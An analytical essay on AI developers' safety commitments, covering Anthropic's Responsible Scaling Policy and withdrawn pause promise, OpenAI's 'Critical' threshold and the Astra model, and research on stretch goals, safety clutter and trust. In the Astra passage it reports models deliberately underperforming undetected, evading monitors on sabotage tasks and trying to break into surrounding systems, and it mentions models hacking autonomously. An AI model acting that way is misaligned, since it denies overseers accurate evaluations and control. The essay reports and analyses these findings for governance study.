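Karnofsky calls a public goal with this effect a forcing function. Anthropic's official penalty for missing the ASL-3 standard was a pause, but Karnofsky doubts that such a policy would slow any leading AI company much. He also reports that the RSP never made Anthropic's staff put its safety goals above everything else. In his account, the RSP worked mostly because everyone knew that the company's leaders had publicly backed the goal. Anyone who endangered the goal could expect an argument with somebody senior, and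 missing it would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders, and affect performance reviews.

Publication had a similar effect after the deadline. When Anthropic activated the safeguards, it released a report explaining why it believed they met the standard. Since then, when someone has proposed an exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. This can influence people even if they don't expect a pause. A small consequence that people expect probably affects everyday decisions more than a huge one they don't expect.

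It is hard to know what Anthropic would have done without the policy. The company notes that some competitors have built similar classifiers for biological weapons. They may have followed Anthropic's example, or any developer might have wanted classifiers once its models knew enough biology. Karnofsky is unsure whether protection on these few subjects was worth the effort.

Karnofsky is more doubtful about the security half of ASL-3. The policy led Anthropic to invest more in protecting its models' weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy the large files unnoticed. He considers that a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many other threats. The disagreement about insiders also made the target less useful. He thinks protecting the weights from technically skilled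 insiders was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic would probably have met the easier version of the standard even without the new limits.

### When the required safeguards are out of reach

Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood that these levels would require the company to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, concluded that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable of these attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Yet Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way for the company to have been ready in time without pausing, potentially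 for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

The urgency that had helped with ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a faster time by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record.

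The effect on risk assessment was potentially more dangerous. Under an if-then commitment, someone who thinks the promised response would be a mistake can avoid it only by breaking the commitment, changing it, or concluding that the model lacks the capability that would trigger the response.

Suppose a company's experts think there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, they expect releasing it without safeguards to cause $1 billion of harm. Safeguards that cost $50 million are worth applying if the chance is above 5%, but a pause that costs $900 million is worth it only if the chance is above 90%. An honest expert who estimates 50% might therefore favour the safeguards but not the pause. If the commitment requires a pause, and permits no other response, once the company finds that the model has crossed the threshold, the expert has a reason to ask for more proof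 before agreeing that it has, and can do so without lying.

AI tests often leave room for this. Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

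Karnofsky writes that there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards would be strong enough, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

Both statements come from an insider who had argued for about a year that Anthropic should change the policy, and who led the drafting of the new version. Evidence that the pressure was harmful would strengthen his case for dropping the promise to pause. His assurance that it led to no unreasonable calls also suits Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it. But it is reasonable to believe that the pressure existed, because the incentives make it likely and an adviser's admission that people felt pressure to understate a danger reflects poorly on the company. It is not known whether the pressure changed any of Anthropic's conclusions.

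Anthropic's behavior at ASL-3 offers a rough comparison. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and Karnofsky reports that more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This caution required some work and probably annoyed some customers. At the higher levels, caution would have meant stopping, and Anthropic changed the policy before it had to decide whether to stop.

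A critic could answer that the pressure showed the commitment was working. If a company can't protect a dangerous model, finding that it has one should have serious consequences, and an outsider could make that finding instead. Karnofsky replies that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. On that view, the company was under pressure to avoid a response that wouldn't have helped. If he is wrong, it relieved the pressure by giving up the protection, and in either case the new policy didn't make the weights any harder to steal.

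Karnofsky also worries about less dramatic harms. Staff who consider a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. A team told to have 50 experts attack a model, for example, might hire the cheapest 50. A poor requirement can also take people away from better safety work, since those who carry it out are often those who care most about safety. And colleagues who lose time to rules that seem to achieve little may turn against safety policies in general. These concerns are plausible, but he gives few examples of them happening.

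### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI has had to make the kind of finding that Anthropic avoided. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "Critical" level above the "High" level that it applied to GPT-5.3-Codex. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems"
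- devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a broad goal

If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it published the framework in April 2025, although it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. The company could therefore decide for itself what would end the halt. A separate provision required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI would also judge whether they did. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards hardly mention how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

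OpenAI's framework also leaves the findings to people with a stake in the outcome. An internal group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

The threshold first came into dispute after the Hugging Face hack in July 2026. The hack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the hack met the Critical definition. The models had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. The founder of the Midas Project thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the framework, but acknowledged that its wording left room for doubt. For example, it wasn't clear whether these flaws covered "all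 severity levels".

OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said the unreleased model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated and made inaccessible to its researchers. It promised to review the matter under its framework after completing its investigation. It does not appear to have published a rating for the prototype.

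Deactivating a model protects people at least as well as halting its development, so the missing rating may not have made anyone less safe. But a rating would have shown outsiders how OpenAI interpreted its most important threshold, which they badly wanted to know at the time.

OpenAI handled its next model, Astra, differently. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

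Those restrictions delayed training and used computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to deploy. When the paper was published on August 18, a significant number of Astra jobs and the largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. Before the July incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest. It had since begun to monitor far more of its internal work, and it estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

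OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that Astra was Critical, the first model OpenAI had designated at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on August 28 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

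It isn't clear that OpenAI ever had to halt all development. The company could argue that the duty began only when it found Astra to be Critical, and by then it had specified stricter safeguards. A stricter reader could argue that Astra already had the same abilities on August 7, whatever OpenAI had concluded, and that some of its development continued. OpenAI's actions were closer to a series of partial pauses than to the halt an ordinary reader would expect. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework first but seems not to have done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewriting was still in progress, and two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra under the existing definition.

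Even so, this is fairly good evidence that a company can make an expensive finding about its own model. OpenAI could have avoided the finding by raising the same doubts about wording that had come up in July. For instance, it reported detailed successes against one browser and one operating system, and it could have questioned whether that amounted to "many" critical systems. The finding was easier to make because the test results were striking and because, by September, OpenAI had built safeguards that it considered good enough to let it continue.

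Some of the pressure may have shifted to that last judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes get past the monitors on sabotage tasks. Other results were encouraging. In one test, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI weighed this evidence and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. That may well be right, but the framework gave outsiders no fixed standard to check it against.

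OpenAI has since become more specific. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company published safeguards for research, internal use and release in November. It trains models without an internet connection and has a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An auditor with access could check the 35-second limit by timing a stop.

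### Experiments with very hard goals

Researchers have studied difficult goals for decades, mostly in business. In *The Paradox of Stretch Goals*, Sitkin, See and colleagues (2011) define a stretch goal as one that seems impossible with an organization's current practices, skills and knowledge. They argue that such goals mainly help organizations that have recently done well and have spare resources, because these organizations can experiment and recover from failures, but that struggling organizations are more likely to adopt them, hoping to be rescued. The paper is theoretical and contains no new data.

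By this account, Anthropic was better suited to a stretch goal than most companies because it was growing quickly and had plenty of money, but it lacked time.

In two experiments reported in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017), participants ran a simulated company with either a moderate target or a stretch target. The stretch targets did not improve performance on average. A few participants did much better with them, but many abandoned them for lower targets or just tried to avoid bankruptcy. Stretch targets also made participants more willing to take risks.

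The simulation measured business performance, but its result is more worrying for safety than for business. An investor with shares in many companies may be happy if one large success makes up for several failures, but one developer's excellent security doesn't protect the public when another developer's model weights are stolen.

A 1984 experiment by Miriam Erez and Isaac Zidon suggests why people give up on difficult targets. They gave 140 technicians and engineers increasingly difficult targets on a test of perceptual speed. Harder targets improved participants' performance as long as they accepted them. Once they rejected the targets as too hard, their performance fell as the difficulty rose. This fits Karnofsky's description of Anthropic's staff as working hard towards ASL-3 but not towards the levels above it.

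Achievable goals can also encourage dishonesty, especially when people report on their own success. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, asked participants to make words from sets of letters and check their own work. Participants who had missed a specific target overstated their results more often than those who were told to do their best, whether or not money was at stake. This was particularly true of people who had only just missed their target.

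A student has little to lose by inventing a word in a laboratory, so the experiment doesn't show how AI researchers would behave. But it suggests that a company may be most tempted to claim falsely that it has met its standard when it is close to doing so. A developer that has nearly finished its safeguards can persuade itself that they are good enough more easily than one that is years away from being able to stop state-backed attackers.

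### Safety work that makes nobody safer

Companies can also follow a rule perfectly and get no benefit from it. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018) use the term "safety clutter", in a paper of that name, for procedures, documents and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the actual work safer. They describe three sources of clutter, illustrated here with invented examples:

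- Duplication: an electrician sits through almost the same safety briefing at three sites in one week.
- Generalization: a rule written for work on roofs also applies to someone changing a light bulb from a stepladder.
- Over-specification: a form asks for twelve signatures when only one person checks anything.

Clutter builds up because adding a safety rule is easier than removing one. Managers who add a rule after an accident appear to be addressing the problem, but they may be blamed for the next accident if they remove one. Rae and colleagues argue that clutter takes time away from useful work and makes employees cynical about safety. They support the argument with examples but don't measure whether workplaces with more clutter have more accidents.

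This is close to Karnofsky's worries about wasted staff time and backlash. It also shows a weakness in the idea that commitments go wrong when they are too hard. Most clutter is easy to comply with, so a company could fill its safety framework with such rules, follow nearly all of them, and be no safer. Karnofsky accepts this point and wants goals to be reliably beneficial as well as ambitious and achievable. His doubts about the limits on outgoing data are about whether they are beneficial, since Anthropic managed to put them in place.

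### How exceptions became normal before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather, letting hot gas escape. NASA's engineers had known for years that the O-rings were sometimes damaged. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used official records and interviews to investigate why NASA kept flying.

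The engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would not damage the O-rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, it did. They investigated, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. When more damage appeared on later flights, they repeated these steps, comparing the new damage with what they had already accepted. Each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people become so used to departures from a standard that they no longer see them as departures.

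NASA's written rules did not stop Challenger from launching with a known O-ring problem. In July 1985, the agency made the problem a formal bar to launch, but a manager waived the bar for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The rules allowed waivers, and Vaughan found that the people involved mostly followed procedure and did not knowingly gamble with lives. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their incomplete evidence, in effect asking them to prove that the launch was unsafe, and the company's managers withdrew the recommendation.

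An AI developer in Anthropic's grey zone could easily shift the burden of proof in the same way. If a company has released several models after inconclusive tests and nothing terrible has happened, inconclusive results will begin to look normal. Deciding in advance that an inconclusive test calls for caution would make that shift harder.

Vaughan's book studies one disaster in detail, so it can't show how often people get used to small exceptions and nothing goes wrong. NASA could also have met the O-ring standard by grounding the shuttle and redesigning the joint, as it did after the accident. It chose not to because that would have been slow and expensive, and because its staff had come to believe it wasn't necessary.

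### Does achievability make the difference?

Karnofsky's main lesson is that public goals help when they are ambitious but achievable, and can do harm when they are out of reach. The decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI only partly fit this lesson.

| Decision | What a finding of danger would have required | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Safeguards that it was able to put in place | Applied them without establishing that the model needed them |
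| Anthropic, levels above ASL-3 | Safeguards that were out of reach, so probably a pause | Changed the policy before it had to make a finding |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Protection against the model itself during internal use | Decided on indirect evidence that the requirement didn't apply |
| OpenAI, research prototype, July 2026 | A halt until it had specified new safeguards | Deactivated the model without publishing a rating |
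| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | The same halt | Paused part of its work, strengthened its safeguards and rated the model Critical |

Both Anthropic decisions and the Astra case support Karnofsky's view, but the GPT-5.3-Codex case does not. The protection was probably achievable, since OpenAI introduced broad monitoring of its internal models within months of the dispute. OpenAI still chose the reading that required less work, even though the framework's table lists this protection among the safeguards for High cybersecurity capability and mentions long-range autonomy only in the neighbouring column, which describes the danger.

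The burden that a finding would impose explains these decisions better than the requirement's achievability alone. People are more likely to make an honest finding when they can cope with the consequences and believe it will do some good. An impossible requirement is the extreme case, because no amount of work will satisfy it. But a merely inconvenient requirement can also distort a decision if the evidence is unclear and the people interpreting it would bear the burden. NASA's waivers fit this explanation, as does the experiment in which people who had just missed a target misreported their results.

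Five decisions at two companies are too few to settle the question, especially as the companies chose what to disclose about them. OpenAI may eventually provide a harder test. Under the 2025 framework, if a model becomes Critical in AI self-improvement, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One sign of this would be models improving five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Halting then would interrupt the fastest progress in the company's history, and OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether that pace had lasted long enough to count.

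## How broken and withdrawn promises affect trust in later ones

If a future OpenAI model starts improving that quickly, outsiders will have to guess whether the company will really halt. They can look at what AI companies have done with earlier promises. A broken promise makes a company's next one harder to believe because it is evidence about what kind of company it is.

### Credibility as a guess about the company

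Suppose some companies are "keepers", which honour costly promises 90% of the time, and all the others honour them 30% of the time. An observer who knows little about a particular company thinks there is a 60% chance it is a keeper. For that observer, the chance that the company will honour its next costly promise is 66% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3).

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a company is reliable, where reliable companies keep 90% of their promises and others keep 30%. The company then breaks a promise. Among 100 such companies, 6 of the 60 reliable ones and 28 of the 40 others would have broken it. Only 6 of those 34 are reliable, so the observer should now think there is about an 18% chance that this company is. The chance that it will keep its next promise falls from 66% to about 41%.

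Openly withdrawing a promise damages trust much less than breaking it. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies reliably keep their promises, and that a company finds a promise unworkable and says so before it falls due. If 30% of the reliable companies and 40% of the others would do the same, then 18 reliable companies and 16 others would withdraw. The chance that the company is reliable therefore drops only from 60% to about 53%.

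| What the observer has seen | Chance that the company is a keeper | Chance that it honours its next promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 66% |
| One costly promise kept | 82% | 79% |
| One promise broken | 18% | 41% |
| One promise openly withdrawn | 53% | 62% |
| Three promises openly withdrawn | 39% | 53% |

The drop after one withdrawal is small only because keepers withdraw unworkable promises nearly as often as the others do. If just 10% of keepers withdrew such promises, the 60% would fall to 27%. So people who argue about a withdrawn promise often disagree about what a trustworthy company would have done in the same position.

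Trust can also recover. If a company kept two difficult promises in a row after one breach, trust in it would rise back above 60%. Keeping easy promises wouldn't help, because both kinds of company keep them.

All of these numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. It has two fixed kinds of company, but real companies change leaders and face competition they didn't expect. A calculating company might keep several small promises to earn trust and then break a more demanding one. A company can also break a promise because it is badly organized rather than dishonest, in which case an observer might still trust it with something easier. The observer also has to know what the company promised and notice the breach. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, people could not agree on what it had promised.

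### How the promise to pause changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic promised, in the words "we commit to pause", to stop scaling up its models or delay releasing them if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency.

Anthropic widened the clause in October 2024. Under the new wording, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and if this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would be small in that case. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. The exception had previously required an emergency, but now one competitor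 with weaker safeguards could trigger it, which is a fairly ordinary situation in a race between several companies.

The summary of that version does not mention this. Anthropic described the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and its list of the most notable changes leaves out the wider clause.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

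| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | When it could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever it couldn't follow the safety procedures for a model's level | An "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless developer |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Whenever it hadn't put the required safeguards in place | A competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
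| 3.0 (February 2026) | It had a clear lead with a highly capable model, or all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures that it hadn't yet matched | Any other situation, as long as it explained its reasoning |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in version 3.0, but in other cases it "would strongly consider pausing" | As in version 3.0 |

Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations, but both require strong evidence about its competitors. Neither covers the situation Anthropic was worried about, a close race with at least one careless company. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match them, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do, or if it is clearly ahead.

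In its new policy, Anthropic turned protecting model weights against state-backed attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped a threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to publish a case that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. The new policy has only a higher threshold, roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

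The timing of that change looks bad. On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". But it still published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, as it had said it would when it launched the previous model. It had also been working on the new policy for some time. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, says staff were discussing something similar in January 2025.

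Anthropic kept much of the policy. It promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. The board still had to approve changes, staff could still report violations anonymously, and an outside reviewer would check about once a year whether the company had followed its main procedures.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" but will publicly grade itself on. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a report if an important part of its argument is that other developers' models are dangerous too. Outside experts have to review a report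 only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

Later versions of Anthropic's policy restored a little of what critics wanted back. In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic wrote that it was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report. The July wording, that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing", favors pausing more than anything in version 3.0, but it doesn't commit the company to doing so.

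### Was it a promise?

The people who argued about version 3.0 agreed more than their tone suggests. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's harshest critics, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also thought the company should be held accountable for having published it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting it wasn't going to keep its promises, then argues at length that it broke them.

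Karnofsky answers that people mistook a revisable policy for a binding one. A good deal of evidence supports him. The policy always allowed the board to amend it. METR's original description of scaling policies included an escape clause, and so did Karnofsky's own essay on if-then commitments. A long pause by one company was never a core part of his plan. He also thinks that anyone designing the first policy for a new kind of risk should expect to change it drastically. If so, a company that never revised its policy would be more worrying than one that did. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and wishes the first version of the policy hadn't given that impression.

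Habryka replies that Anthropic's staff did much more than leave an impression. He recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and some saying they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the models from state-backed hackers. When someone complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the bold type on the second page, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy".

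Hubinger has since said he meant only that the text set clear limits, not that Anthropic would never change them. His comment can be read that way, and Thomas also thinks critics have taken it out of context. But that assurance would have done little to reassure the person he was answering, who wanted to know whether Anthropic would actually stop.

A promise still means something when its maker has the right to amend it. Anthropic had at least promised to follow its policy until it openly changed it. But most people would expect "we commit to pause" to apply even when pausing requires a large sacrifice. If a gym offers refunds to unhappy members and cancels the offer just before the first member complains, it has followed its terms, but few people would say it kept its word.

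The texts support a middle position, that Anthropic made a real promise in 2023, made it much more conditional in October 2024, and did little to tell people about the change. Thomas, who prefers the new policy, nearly concedes this. He says that the early text and many employees' statements gave a far more "ironclad" picture than was justified, that this showed poor judgement, and that he was among the employees who got it wrong.

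### Who relied on it?

If nobody acted on the promise, withdrawing it did little harm. Karnofsky says he has seen many claims that people relied on it, but surprisingly few details about who they were and what they did.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, thinks Anthropic benefited from the policy by using it to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas agrees that the policy played some part in recruitment, but thinks talk of Anthropic not advancing the AI frontier mattered more. He disputes the point about regulation, because the aim had been to show that if-then commitments worked so that governments could turn them into law.

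Thomas's admission about recruitment is the most persuasive evidence, because he had no reason to invent it. The rest is mostly people's memories of conversations within a small community, and many of those people already disliked what Anthropic was doing. It also matters what people gave up by relying on the promise. An engineer who took a job because of it can resign, but won't get back the two years spent making Anthropic's models more powerful. The public would have been harmed most if a lawmaker had decided against a stricter law because the companies seemed to be restraining themselves. That could have happened, but the critics have not named such a lawmaker.

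People who had never believed the promise had no trust in it to lose. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the policy, and asked only that others stop being surprised.

### Does notice excuse a withdrawal?

Williams and Freund make the best case for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise in advance and explain why. They compare this with two other options Anthropic had if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. It could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed that pausing would have left it unable to do safety research. Or it could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but that would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer Anthropic's choice, although they admit that their first reaction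 to it was "rather negative" and that Anthropic lost some people's trust.

Mowshowitz agrees that an open withdrawal shows more integrity than a silent breach later, but objects that being right to withdraw a promise doesn't free a company from the consequences of having made it. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the point of a commitment is to let people rely on it when circumstances turn unfavourable, and Anthropic withdrew this one because circumstances had turned unfavourable.

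Advance notice that a promise will be withdrawn helps less when people have already given something up because of it. If a friend promises to drive you to hospital and cancels a week ahead, you can book a taxi. If you sold your car because of the promise, a week's notice helps much less. Anthropic's notice protected people who were still deciding in February 2026 whether to trust the company, but it did little for those who had already decided in 2023.

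There is also a practical reason to treat open withdrawals more gently than breaches. If critics are equally angry about both, a company that can't keep a promise does better to say nothing and hope nobody checks. But critics can't be gentle about repeated withdrawals indefinitely. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalls Anthropic employees reassuring him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. When it abandoned that idea, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. In the model, a third open withdrawal leaves the company with a 39% chance of being a keeper. It is even less clear whether the talk about the frontier was a promise than whether the pause was.

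Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and publish Risk Reports, and outsiders can at least check whether the reports appear, so Mowshowitz goes too far in concluding that it now has "no commitments, only statements of intent". Williams and Freund more usefully argue that Anthropic could have made more firm promises that it was able to keep. They suggest a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain capability level.

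### What Anthropic did without the promise

The months since February provide some evidence about how Anthropic treats its new commitments. In April, it announced that it had met two goals from its first roadmap by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Another goal was to build an automated system that would match all the outside participants in its reward programme combined at finding jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed this goal on October 6, almost three months early. It also published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August. These are good signs, but Anthropic graded its own work and had deliberately chosen goals it thought it could reach.

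*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share filing from November 10 in which Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI research. The threshold is about the pace of progress, and the policy gives the example of effective compute increasing 81-fold in a year when it would normally increase ninefold. Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold.

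Under the 2025 policy, a model with roughly this ability would have required safeguards that Karnofsky considered out of reach, so Anthropic would have had to pause or use its escape clause. The new policy required neither, but on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect its model weights and improve its alignment work. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

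Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. Six weeks may not be long enough to count. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. He had himself recommended 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

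The delay is evidence that Anthropic will give up some of its lead for safety. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic keeps its word, because Anthropic hadn't promised the delay. An overseer who mainly wants careful companies may care more about the willingness to give up a lead. But someone who has to plan ahead, such as a regulator deciding whether a law is necessary, needs to know what a company will do next year, and good behaviour that nobody could have predicted doesn't help much with that.

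Amodei's pledge about outside evaluators is a better test of whether Anthropic keeps its promises. In September, he committed the company to giving them access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November, so it had started to carry out at least one fairly demanding promise within three months.

### Did rivals copy the promise, and then the retreat?

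One company's promise can also affect what others promise. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by March 2026, and Williams and Freund report that many used Anthropic's as a model. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has a stake in believing this, and outsiders can't easily check it.

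Companies copied the format of safety frameworks more readily than the substance. Thomas, for example, thinks other developers adopted if-then commitments only to a limited extent. Governments also contributed to the spread of frameworks, since most of the companies that published one had promised to do so at the Seoul summit.

Mowshowitz feared that rivals would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, as did Williams and Freund. Neither piece names a company that had done so, although both came out within about five weeks of version 3.0. The order of events also counts against simple imitation. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI gave itself room to relax its requirements in response to competitors. OpenAI could have taken the idea from the escape clause that Anthropic had widened six months before OpenAI's change. But both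 companies faced the same competitive pressure, and either could have thought of it independently.

In August, OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra and declared the model Critical. This is some evidence that Anthropic's retreat didn't make other companies careless, since OpenAI would have been a likely example. But the Hugging Face hack gave OpenAI strong reasons of its own to act, so the retreat may still have had an effect. OpenAI's response does suggest that a serious incident can matter more than a rival's written policy.

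The retreat may have done more damage to trust in the whole industry. Many observers thought that Anthropic was the company most likely to keep a costly promise. When it withdrew one, they had reason to doubt other companies' promises too, even though those companies had done nothing new. In the model, they would lower the 90% figure for keepers as well as their opinion of Anthropic. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't, and an overseer could reasonably ask why anyone should believe a company that does.

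### Missed climate targets that nobody noticed

All of this assumes that people notice when a company breaks a promise and treat the company differently afterwards. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu tested that assumption in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025). They checked the outcomes of 1,041 companies' targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020.

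Of these companies, 88 (8%) missed their targets. Another 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets without disclosing the results. If all of those companies missed their targets too, the failure rate would be 39%.

The companies that missed their targets suffered very little for it. The researchers found hardly any press coverage of the failures, no significant reaction in share prices, and no significant fall in the companies' environmental ratings. Yet companies had gained more favourable press coverage and better environmental ratings when they first announced their targets.

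With only 88 failures, the study could have missed a small effect on share prices. Investors may also have expected the failures, or never cared about the targets. The pandemic cut emissions in 2020, so some companies may have met their targets by luck.

AI companies attract much closer attention. A few watchdogs compare their policies line by line, and the Wall Street Journal and TIME both reported on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. But this attention doesn't necessarily lead to punishment. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic went public in what The Straits Times calls a record-breaking debut. This doesn't show that investors had forgiven a broken promise, because a share price reflects expected profits, and an investor may well prefer a company that isn't bound to pause.

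Even the close attention is patchy, as the month-long delay before the press picked up xAI's breach of its honesty threshold shows.

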